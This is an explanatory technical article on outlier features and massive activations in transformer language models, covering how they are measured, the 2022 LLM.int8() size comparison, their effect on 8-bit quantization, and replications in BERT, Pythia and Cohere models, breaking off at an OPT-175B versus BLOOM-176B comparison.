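# How outlier features in language models emerge with model size and during training

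## What outlier features are and how they are measured

Outlier features are a handful of coordinates in a language model's internal vectors whose values are many times larger than those of the other coordinates. They occur in transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The same few coordinates are large across different texts, and setting them to zero damages the model's predictions far more than setting the same number of ordinary coordinates to zero. They also undermine attempts to save computation by running a model in low-precision arithmetic. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported that outlier features spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters. Researchers still disagree about how far size is the cause, partly because they have counted different things as outliers.

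### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people state a model's size by counting them. Developers often save a copy of the parameters partway through training, and such a copy is a checkpoint. The usual score for a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that did come next:

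$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among 12 candidates, with the right token among them, would score 12.

For each token, the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the hidden state (often also called the residual stream). For a text of $n$ tokens, these vectors form a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. Each column is a channel, also called a dimension, feature or neuron. A small GPT-style model has 768 channels, and one with 6.7 billion parameters has 4,096.

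The hidden state passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the update for the Llama family, whose design many other open models follow:

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i))$$

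Here $\mathbf{H}_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the block's computation. Since each block only adds to the hidden state, a huge value that one block adds to a channel stays there until a later block cancels it.

RMSNorm is a normalization layer, a step that brings each token's vector to a standard size before a block uses it. For a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$,

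$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} h_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is a learned weight for channel $j$. LayerNorm, the other common kind, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. With either one, multiplying the whole vector by 10 leaves the output as it was. And before the learned weights come in, no value can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 channels.

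### What one large value does to 8-bit arithmetic

Quantization means storing or multiplying numbers at lower precision. Going from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers roughly halves the memory that a model needs. The most common recipe finds the largest absolute value $m$ in a set of numbers and turns every number $x$ into an integer between −127 and 127:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{m}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{m}{127}\,q$$

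The value that comes back is $\hat{x}$, and the step between neighbouring values is $m/127$. Dettmers works through an example in a blog post about the 2022 findings, with ten values from one row of a hidden state:

| Original value | Back from 8 bits, outlier included | Back from 8 bits, outlier left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
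| −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −0.29 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −0.38 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| −67.0 | −67.0 | (left out) |

With −67.0 in the row, the step is 67/127, or about 0.53, so −0.23 rounds to 0. The nine ordinary values round to only four of the 255 available integers. Without the outlier, the largest magnitude is 2.11, the step is about 0.017, and every value is recovered to within 0.01. Dettmers reports a mean error of 0.12 for the row with the outlier, compared with 0.015 for typical rows without one, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

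Giving each token its own scale does not help much, because an outlier feature fills a column and so puts one huge value into nearly every row. A separate scale for each channel would isolate the outlier, but the next matrix multiplication sums over channels, so the different scales cannot be factored out of the result. In a 13-billion-parameter model, 8-bit quantization with a single scale raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Dettmers and colleagues brought it back to 12.45 by giving rows and columns their own scales and keeping the outlier channels at 16 bits.

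### Four measures

That repair also supplied the first measure. Dettmers and colleagues count channel $j$ as an outlier feature if values of magnitude 6 or more turn up in that same channel in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. For a model with $L$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, let $N_l$ be the number of tokens at which $|X^{(l)}_{\alpha,j}| \ge 6$ in layer $l$ (the index $\alpha$ runs over tokens). The rule is then

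$$\frac{\#\{l : N_l \ge 1\}}{L} \ge 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{l} N_l \ge 0.06$$

All three numbers were chosen by experiment. Keeping everything above a magnitude of 6 at 16 bits was enough to stop perplexity from getting worse. The two percentages were set so that only one outlier would be detected in the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, so the count for small models partly reflects that choice. The 6 is a plain magnitude, not a number of standard deviations, although Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as a six-sigma rule in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*.

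The percentage requirements greatly reduce the number of channels that count as outliers. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied the cut-off of 6 without them to a 200-million-parameter model and found 20 to 60 outlier channels, out of 1,280, in a typical layer.

Kurtosis avoids cut-offs altogether. In the version that He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use, one first computes the size $s_j$ of each channel as its root mean square over all tokens, and then compares the channels:

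$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} X_{\alpha,j}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The result is 1 when all channels are the same size and approaches $d$ when one channel is much larger than the rest. For example, if one of 768 channels has size 60 and the other 767 have size 1, the mean fourth power is $(60^4 + 767)/768 \approx 16{,}876$. The mean square is $(60^2 + 767)/768 \approx 5.69$, and its square is about 32.3. Dividing the first by the second gives about 522, out of a maximum of 768.

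Kurtosis depends on width. The same channel of size 60 gives a kurtosis of 522 among 768 channels and about 897 among 4,096. This complicates comparisons across model sizes, since larger models are wider. Kurtosis also falls as the number of outlier channels grows. If $k$ equally large channels dominate, it is about $d/k$, so six dominant channels out of 768 give roughly 128. A drop in kurtosis can therefore mean that outliers shrank or that more channels became outliers.

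Elhage and colleagues instead compute kurtosis separately for each token's vector and then average over tokens. Their baseline is 3. If the coordinate axes of the hidden state had no special role, a model would store its information along random directions, and the coordinates would look like draws from a bell curve (a Gaussian), which has a kurtosis of 3. When they rotated the hidden state at random, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. It was far higher in the unrotated model, which is one reason researchers later suspected Adam, the standard optimizer, which treats the axes as special. Pure Gaussian noise scores 3 by this method but about 1 by the formula of He and colleagues, because that formula first averages over many tokens, which gives every channel nearly the same size.

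The max-to-median ratio is simpler. For each token, divide the largest absolute value by the median one, and then combine the tokens, usually by taking the mean:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathbf{X}) = \underset{\alpha}{\mathrm{mean}}\left(\frac{\max_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}{\mathrm{median}_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}\right)$$

This ratio is 60 in the 768-channel example, and it would still be 60 in a wider model. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, use a ratio that looks the same but take the maximum and the median over all the tokens of a text at once. The two versions give the same result when the outlier appears at every token, but they can differ by a factor of a thousand when it appears at only one.

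The last measure is a rule for single extreme values, or massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, proposed it as a loose criterion: a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, write it as a test for a whole model, which has massive activations if

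$$\max(|\mathbf{h}|) > 100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(|\mathbf{h}|) \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|\mathbf{h}|)$$

Most recent models pass. Chen and colleagues tested 24 open checkpoints with a per-token version of the rule, and 20 met it.

### Outlier features and massive activations

An outlier feature is a channel of the hidden state that has large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single very large value in one channel at one token. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text contains at most four of them. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median activation of 0.2. LLaMA2-13B has only two massive activations, both at the first token.

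Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier features and massive activations occur in the same channels. In both models, they counted a channel as an outlier feature if it met the cut-off rule in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and none of these channels had massive activations.

The separation does not hold everywhere. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen team, exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) similarly found that certain channels in GPT2-Medium are outliers at all positions and most extreme at the first. They still argue that the persistent outliers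 need their own explanation, because whatever makes the first token unusual does little to explain the large values in the same channels at other positions.

The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS has persistent outliers without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found channels that are large at nearly every token, which they call residual sinks, but no massive activations. Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in a hidden state of the 20-billion-parameter version, more than 7,000 times the median at that token. Different inputs or a different version of the model might explain the disagreement. The LLaMA2 result is therefore better support for treating the two phenomena as separate, as is an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues changed the attention mechanism and removed massive activations while the persistent channels remained.

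### Absolute and relative size

Two invented cases show how far the measures can diverge. Both have 768 channels, 2,048 tokens and the same activations in every layer. In the first, one channel is 60 at every token and all other activations are 1. In the second, one channel is 2,000 at a single token and all other activations are 0.2.

| Measure | One channel at 60 throughout | One cell at 2,000 | If every value were 25 times smaller |
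|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off rule | Outlier feature | Nothing | The channel no longer counts (2.4) |
| Kurtosis, as in He and colleagues | 522 | 744 | No change |
| Max-to-median ratio, mean over tokens | 60 | 5.9 | No change |
| Max-to-median ratio, whole text at once | 60 | 10,000 | No change |
| Massive-activation rule | Nothing | Massive activation | The cell no longer counts (80) |

Kurtosis is high in both cases, so on its own it cannot tell an outlier feature from a massive activation.

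The last column matters most for later disputes. The fixed cut-off depends entirely on absolute scale, and the massive-activation rule depends on it through its threshold of 100. Kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio do not depend on it. He et al. argue that a measure of outliers should be independent of scale, and the design of the network supports this. Multiplying the token embeddings and the output of every block by 25 would make the hidden states 25 times larger, but the normalization layers would divide the factor out and the model would make the same predictions. Values could then exceed a cut-off of 6 in the scaled model but not in the original. The 8-bit recipe does not depend on scale either, because multiplying a whole row by 25 yields the same integers.

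Real models do differ this much. Chen and colleagues report a median magnitude of 13.9 at the token where Qwen2.5-1.5B peaks, so more than half of the channels there would exceed a cut-off of 6. Yet the model's peak of 7,968 does not qualify as a massive activation, because it is only about 570 times the median. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that Pythia-14M, a tiny research model, has the characteristic spike in its hidden states, although its top values stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median. They tracked the ratio of the top values to the median instead of applying the thresholds.

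The cut-off of 6 makes some sense in its original setting. Dettmers and colleagues looked at the attention projections and the first feed-forward layer, most of which receive the hidden state after normalization. Values there have a standard scale, apart from the learned weights $\gamma_j$, so 6 is roughly six times the typical size. However, the weights can change a channel's scale considerably. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that this learned rescaling creates additional outlier channels. Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.006, against an average near 1, on the channels that are largest before normalization. A channel can thus be an outlier before normalization and ordinary after it, or the reverse, so measurements taken at the two points may differ for the same model even if both are correct.

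Activations with a large absolute size can overflow float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers much above 65,500. Owen and colleagues had to run Google's Gemma-3 models in 32-bit arithmetic because the activations exceeded that limit, and Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter version.

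## The 2022 comparison of finished models from 117 million to 13 billion parameters

The claim that outlier features spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters comes from measurements of ten existing models. Dettmers and colleagues ran text through each model and recorded which channels met their criteria for outlier features. Four of the models were OpenAI's GPT-2 family, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Five were models Meta had trained with its Fairseq software, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The last was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI.

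A comparison of finished models can show that outliers and size go together, but it cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in other ways. OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI each used their own training code and text, and GPT-J has a newer method of encoding the order of tokens. The team saw this variety as an advantage, because a software bug is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in models from three training frameworks and in two different programs for running them. This is good evidence that the outliers are real, but weaker evidence about the role of size, since most sizes in the study have only one model. The study has no error bars, because measuring the same model twice gives the same numbers and nobody trained a second copy of any model to see how much the result depends on chance.

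### Fitting the rule to the smallest model

The rule's two percentages, 25% of layers and 6% of token positions, come from the small models, where outliers were erratic. A channel there might be large in some layers for one text but not for the next, whereas in the large models a channel was an outlier in most layers or in none. Dettmers and colleagues wanted a short list of channels to study, so they tuned both percentages on their smallest model until only one outlier was left. The next candidate in that model appeared in only one layer, which they took as a sign that the percentages were reasonable.

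They describe this smallest model as having 125 million parameters, but in their results the model with one outlier is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, while Fairseq's 125-million-parameter model has two. They probably mean the GPT-2 model, whose true size is about 124 million. It scores exactly 25% and 6% because its scores set the rule's thresholds, so its row is more a calibration point than a finding.

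The rule also sets a minimum for every other row. A channel must cover a quarter of the layers to count, so no model with an outlier feature can score below 25%. Dettmers and colleagues write that large features first appear in about 25% of layers and then gradually spread to the rest. They measured the spread, but the starting figure is the minimum their rule allows.

These are their results, from the highest perplexity to the lowest:

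| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Quartiles of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −8, −7, −6 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 6, 7, 8 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −40, −23, −11 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −9, −6, 9 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −11, −9, −7 |
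| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −33, −21, −11 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −25, −16, −9 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −21, −17, −14 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −44, −40, −35 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −63, −58, −45 |

The perplexities are for C4, a collection of web pages. The middle number in the last column is the median value of the outlier. Values in ordinary channels are usually between −3.5 and 3.5.

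### A jump by size and a curve by perplexity

The largest change comes between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model. Both have six outlier channels, but the share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 28% to 75%. (In their main text, Dettmers and colleagues give rounder starting figures, 65% and 35%.)

For a text of 2,048 tokens and a model of 32 layers, the team calculates about 50,000 outliers (2,048 × 32 × 0.75) in the inputs to each of three types of operation: the attention block's first projections, its output projection and the first half of the feed-forward block. The total is about 150,000 outliers per text, all in six of the model's 4,096 channels.

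Dettmers and colleagues call this change a phase shift. But the models on either side of the gap come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause. In *outlier features*, the blogger arb8020 later applied the same rule to Qwen3 models of several sizes and found no such jump.

When the team plotted the same ten models against perplexity instead of parameter count, coverage appeared to rise along a smooth, exponential curve as perplexity fell. They concluded that emergence measured this way is not sudden, and that researchers might be able to predict it from trends in smaller models. However, the curve is a smoothed line through ten points, and the points do not all rise. Coverage of token positions drops from 47% to 18% between the Fairseq models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, even though the larger model has lower perplexity.

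The number of outlier channels follows perplexity more closely than it follows model size. From the highest perplexity to the lowest, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Dettmers and colleagues call this relationship strictly monotonic, which is slightly too strong because some counts are tied, but the count never falls as perplexity improves. When the models are ordered by size, the count falls once, from four in Fairseq's 1.3-billion-parameter model to two in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The Fairseq model has the lower perplexity, at 15.9 against 21.0.

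The team inferred from this that perplexity matters more than size, and that size is one of several influences, along with the amount and quality of training data. This is plausible, but the evidence against size comes from that single pair of models, which differ in more than quality. Meta's training text included news and web pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which C4 also comes, so the Fairseq model's lower perplexity may partly reflect familiar text. The comparison cannot show whether better models have more outliers or only Fairseq models do.

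Outliers also increase in magnitude with model size. The median value of the most common outlier, ignoring its sign, is about 17 in GPT-J, 40 at 6.7 billion parameters and 58 at 13 billion. Dettmers and colleagues say that outliers grow rapidly once they occur in every layer. In *Accessible Foundation Models*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the 2022 findings, Dettmers (2024) plots this growth against perplexity. The rise in magnitude looks abrupt even on that axis, where the spread of outliers through the layers is supposed to look smooth.

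Among the smaller models, outlier magnitude does not rise steadily with size. The median magnitudes for the five Fairseq models, from smallest to largest, are 23, 21, 16, 40 and 58. A quarter of the outlier values in the smallest Fairseq model are −40 or lower, as extreme as the median at 6.7 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 models, the median stays between 6 and 9. Below 6.7 billion parameters, outlier magnitude depended more on who trained the model than on its size.

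### Setting the outlier channels to zero

Dettmers and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the large values, which could be a harmless by-product of training. They set the outlier channels to zero and measured how attention and perplexity changed.

An attention block gives each token a set of probabilities, summing to 1, over the tokens it can draw information from. The team recorded the largest of these probabilities for each token, both with the outlier channels intact and with them zeroed just before the block's projections. They tested each layer separately and passed the normal values on to the next, so that damage could not build up across layers. Zeroing the outliers made attention much less concentrated, reducing the top probability from about 40% to about 20% on average.

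To measure perplexity, they let the effects of zeroing the outlier channels carry through the whole network. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, which would take a model from 13.3 to roughly 93 to 146. When they zeroed seven randomly chosen ordinary channels as a control, perplexity rose by 0.1% and the top attention probability fell by between 0.02% and 0.3%.

The very large gap between the two results shows that the models need these channels to have their normal values, but it does not show what the channels do. The control matched the number of channels but not the size of the change. Moving a value from −40 to 0 alters a hidden state far more than moving one from 0.5 to 0, and every later layer was trained with the −40 in place. Replacing each outlier with its average value would have been a more informative test, because it would have kept the typical size and removed only the variation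 from token to token.

Attention already depended heavily on outlier channels in the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Zeroing its only outlier channel cut the top attention probability from 45% to 19%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model, zeroing six channels cut it from 35% to 13%, a slightly smaller drop in percentage points. The largest drop, from 55% to 10%, was in GPT-J, which is smaller than the size at which the shift supposedly occurs. Dettmers and colleagues do not break down the perplexity results by model, so it is unclear whether overall performance also depended on outliers at such small sizes.

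### Where 8-bit arithmetic fails

The practical reason for studying outliers was that 8-bit quantization stopped working in large models. Dettmers and colleagues tested several recipes on the five Fairseq models. The simplest, absmax, divides by the largest absolute value, here with a single scale for a whole matrix. Zeropoint quantization instead fits the integers to the range between the lowest and highest values. The last two recipes in the table give each row of the hidden states and each column of the weights its own scale.

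| C4 perplexity | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Zeropoint, one scale | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, scales by row and column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier channels at 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

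Absmax quantization with one scale raises perplexity by about 4% at 1.3 billion parameters, 5% at 2.7 billion, 10% at 6.7 billion and 53% at 13 billion. The team says that the shift in outlier coverage coincides with the start of quantization failure. That is roughly right, but the severe failure comes at the next model size, 13 billion. The 8-bit model with 6.7 billion parameters still has lower perplexity than the 8-bit model with 2.7 billion, while the one with 13 billion has higher perplexity than the one with 1.3 billion.

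Outliers affect all the layers and about three quarters of the tokens in both of the two largest models, so their spread cannot explain the difference between the models. Their magnitude is a more likely explanation, and Dettmers and colleagues call it the core reason for the failure, because larger outliers mean coarser rounding for all the other values.

The success of zeropoint quantization supports this explanation. Most outlier channels are one-sided, with values that are always negative or always positive. This is true of all six in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and six of the seven at 13 billion. Suppose an outlier sits at −60 and everything else lies between −3.5 and 3.5. Absmax has to cover −60 to 60 in steps of 60/127, or about 0.47, and almost half of its integers go unused. Zeropoint covers only −60 to 3.5, in steps of 63.5/254, or 0.25. The 13-billion-parameter model has a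 perplexity of 13.94 with zeropoint and 19.08 with absmax. Once the team moved the outlier channels out of the 8-bit calculation, zeropoint no longer had an advantage in the large models, as one would expect if the outliers had caused the lopsided range.

Moving those channels to 16 bits is also the study's clearest evidence of cause and effect. At 13 billion parameters, it lowers perplexity from 16.48 to 12.45, the same as the unquantized model's, while more than 99.9% of the values stay at 8 bits. ZeroQuant, which uses finer scales but doesn't treat outliers separately, lost significant accuracy on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

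Yet the worst damage in the table is to the smallest model, where absmax more than triples perplexity, from 25.65 to 87.76. Outliers seem to be only part of the reason. With scales for the rows of the hidden states but not for the columns of the weights, perplexity was 30.93, and keeping the outlier channels at 16 bits barely improved it, to 30.76. With scales for both, keeping those channels at 16 bits lowered perplexity from 35.84 to 25.83. Coarse rounding of the weights therefore caused some of the damage. A model can be hard to quantize even if it doesn't have outliers in every layer, so a quantization failure is weak evidence of a shift unless someone has also looked at the activations.

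Dettmers and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, measuring average accuracy on four standard tasks of common-sense reasoning and word prediction. With scales by row and column, 8-bit accuracy broke down once models reached 6.7 billion parameters and fell to random guessing in larger models. With the outlier channels kept at 16 bits, accuracy matched that of the original models up to 175 billion parameters. The table of outlier counts does not include any OPT models, so the location of the shift in this family is an inference from the accuracy curve.

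The team also suspected that outliers would destabilize ordinary 16-bit training above 6.7 billion parameters, but did not test this. Multiplying two values of 60 gives 3,600, and the sum of 19 such products exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

### The more speculative account

Dettmers's blog post accompanying the research includes findings that were too hard to verify for the paper. It describes how more layers come to use the same channel for outliers as models grow. In models of about 125 million parameters, outliers start in the attention projections. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion, they also appear in the feed-forward blocks and the attention outputs, and some neighbouring layers begin to use the same channel, although the channel still varies between layers and between batches of text. About 60% of layers use the same channel from 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all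 of them do at 6.7 billion.

The percentages for the larger models match the published table reasonably well. The idea that layers learn to coordinate is an interpretation. It treats separate finished models as stages of one process, although no model in the study grew from one size to the next.

Dettmers suggests that coordination is useful because outliers let a model switch other features off. In the post's example, one channel is near −60 at every token. Multiplying that channel by 1 adds about −60 to an output, and multiplying it by −1 adds about 60. For a token with the values 0, 1, −60 and 4, the example's weights produce two outputs of −65 and two of 55. A softmax, the function that turns attention scores into probabilities, then gives the first two a probability of almost zero and the others 0.5 each. A layer could thus suppress an output by changing the sign of one weight, as long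 as the large value was always in the same channel.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example is constructed and does not measure what any layer does. It also suppresses the same two outputs for every token. A bias, the constant that many layers add to their outputs, could do that without any outlier. Dettmers's larger idea is that transformers have one stream of processing that explains the input and another that removes irrelevant features according to context. The example does not show this context-dependent removal, because a channel with nearly the same value everywhere carries little information about context.

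The post goes on to list several changes that are supposed to follow once all the layers agree:

- Outliers grow from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 at 13 billion. They reach only about 95 in OPT-66B, so the fast growth does not last. The first two figures agree with the published table, and the third appears only in the post.
- Attention becomes very sparse, with a few tokens receiving nearly all of it. The post gives no comparison across sizes. In the paper's results the average top probability is 45% at 2.7 billion parameters, 55% in GPT-J and 35% at 6.7 billion, so attention to the single most favoured token does not increase. Attention could still have narrowed to a handful of tokens, which that number would not reveal.
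- Feed-forward blocks become denser. Dettmers writes that one can normally delete about 30% of the weights in a language model without serious harm, and that after the shift this drops to well below 5%. The post does not describe the experiments behind these numbers.
- Models become more stable, to the point that people could probably run and even train them in less than 8-bit precision if they handled the outliers separately. Dettmers presents this as a belief. It sits oddly beside the paper's worry that outliers would make 16-bit training unstable, unless the separate handling makes all the difference.

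On this basis Dettmers concludes that there are "two types of transformers", one below 6.7 billion parameters and one above, and warns researchers not to generalize from the first to the second. The evidence for such a broad division is weaker than the evidence for the outliers themselves. The removal test is evidence against it, because removing the outlier from the smallest model affected attention much as it did in the large models.

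The post also contains a more optimistic proposal, based on the smooth curve instead of the jump. Researchers who cannot afford to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters could train smaller ones with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion, and measure how outliers develop as perplexity falls. If the effect of a new method changes along with the outliers, they could extrapolate to larger models. This only makes sense if small models already have some outliers, and according to the post they do, down to 125 million parameters. Dettmers nevertheless writes in the abstract of the 2024 thesis that the outlier structures "only emerge at large model scales".

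## Whether other model families show the same threshold

Outliers also occur in models with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found them in six versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The standard version, BERT-base, has about 110 million parameters.

The team looked for outliers in the weights instead of the activations. Every BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned weight and offset for each channel largely determine how big that channel is in the layer's output. A channel counted as an outlier if its weight and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Each model had two or three such channels, but the team relaxed the rule for two models. It required only a third of the layers for BERT-large,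 and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, so the counts can't be used to tell whether outliers reach more layers in bigger models.

The removal test is more informative. Kovaleva and colleagues set the LayerNorm weights of the outlier channels to zero and measured the loss on hidden words (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better):

| Model | Layers | Intact | Random channels zeroed | Outlier channels zeroed |
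|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 4 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Among the first four models, the damage grows steadily with size, but the larger models also have more layers, and the test zeroes the channels in every layer. RoBERTa has as many layers and channels as BERT-base but is damaged far more, so the way a model was trained already affected the result at this scale.

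These results show that small models can have outliers and depend on them, but not whether outliers increase sharply in size or coverage at a particular parameter count.

### The Pythia family

EleutherAI built its nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for comparisons across size. They share the same basic design, and EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps or about 300 billion tokens. A difference between two Pythia models therefore can't be due to differences in text or training code, which complicate the 2022 comparison.

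Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median at the end of training. It was 83 at 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. Across all nine sizes, the ratio rose steeply up to 1 billion parameters, leveled off, and rose again beyond 6 billion.

The second rise begins at about the model size where Dettmers and colleagues reported their shift, but it is small. The ratio grew 28-fold between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and only another 36% by 12 billion. If Pythia has a special size range, it is below 1 billion parameters.

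The 36% difference is too large to be noise from the choice of text, since the margin of error over ten sampled passages is about 3% to 4% for these two models. Chance in training could still explain part of it. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia with different random seeds, and the three largest channels were all different from run to run. They do not report how much the ratio varies between seeds, so it is unclear whether retraining the whole family would produce the same plateau and second rise. The overall increase is better supported, because McClendon and colleagues also found it from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters when they measured the ratio only at the token with the largest activations.

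The Pythia results are good evidence that extreme values grow gradually with size, but they do not directly test the claim that outlier features suddenly spread to every layer. Both teams measured massive activations, and the ratio does not show how many layers or tokens have outliers.

Even in Pythia, size is not the only difference between models. Larger models are wider and usually deeper, and EleutherAI trained them with smaller update steps. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that models with fewer attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) for their width tended toward higher ratios late in training. Larger models also had less training relative to their size, because every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, the 12-billion-parameter model.

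### Applying the original rule to other models

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested the original rule on models they trained at Cohere. They tested several 6-billion-parameter variants with different training settings, plus fully trained models of 410 million to 52 billion parameters. They ran 20 random passages from C4 through each model and counted a channel as an outlier only if it met the rule on all 20. With the cut-off of 6, they found no outlier channels in any of these models.

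They then recalibrated the rule as Dettmers and colleagues had done, by finding the cut-off at which their smallest model had exactly one outlier channel. That cut-off was 4.2. They also tried a relative rule, which flags any value more than four standard deviations above the mean for its token. Dettmers helped them with the replication.

| Model | Channels, cut-off of 4.2 | Layers affected | Channels, relative cut-off | Layers affected |
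|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, fully trained | 1 | 26.3% | 55 | 86.2% |
| 6B, fully trained | 0 | 0% | 7 | 56% |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 6 | 65.5% | 8 | 64.3% |
| Other 6B variants | 0 | 0% | 0 to 2 | up to 42.9% |

Only one variant had outliers at the cut-off of 4.2. The team had trained it in fp16 (float16) with weak weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. It had outliers in six channels and 65.5% of layers, close to GPT-J's six channels and 62% in the 2022 table. The other variants have the same number of parameters but no outliers by this measure, so models of this size don't always have them.

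Cohere's models might have smaller activations overall than Meta's, in which case a fixed cut-off would miss their outliers. The relative rule avoids that problem, but it finds 55 outlier channels in the small model and seven in the large one, the reverse of the expected trend. This may be partly because one very large channel raises the standard deviation for its token, which can leave moderately large channels below the cut-off. The relative counts also did not predict how much accuracy the models lost to quantization. At 8 bits, both models lost about half a point of average accuracy. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that neither version of the rule gave a clear trend.

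### OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B

A contrast between two very large models prompted the study. Meta's OPT-175B loses much of its accuracy in plain 8-bit arithmetic, while BLOOM-176B, from the international research project BigScience, loses little. The two are almost the same size, so a rule based on parameter count would predict the same result for both.

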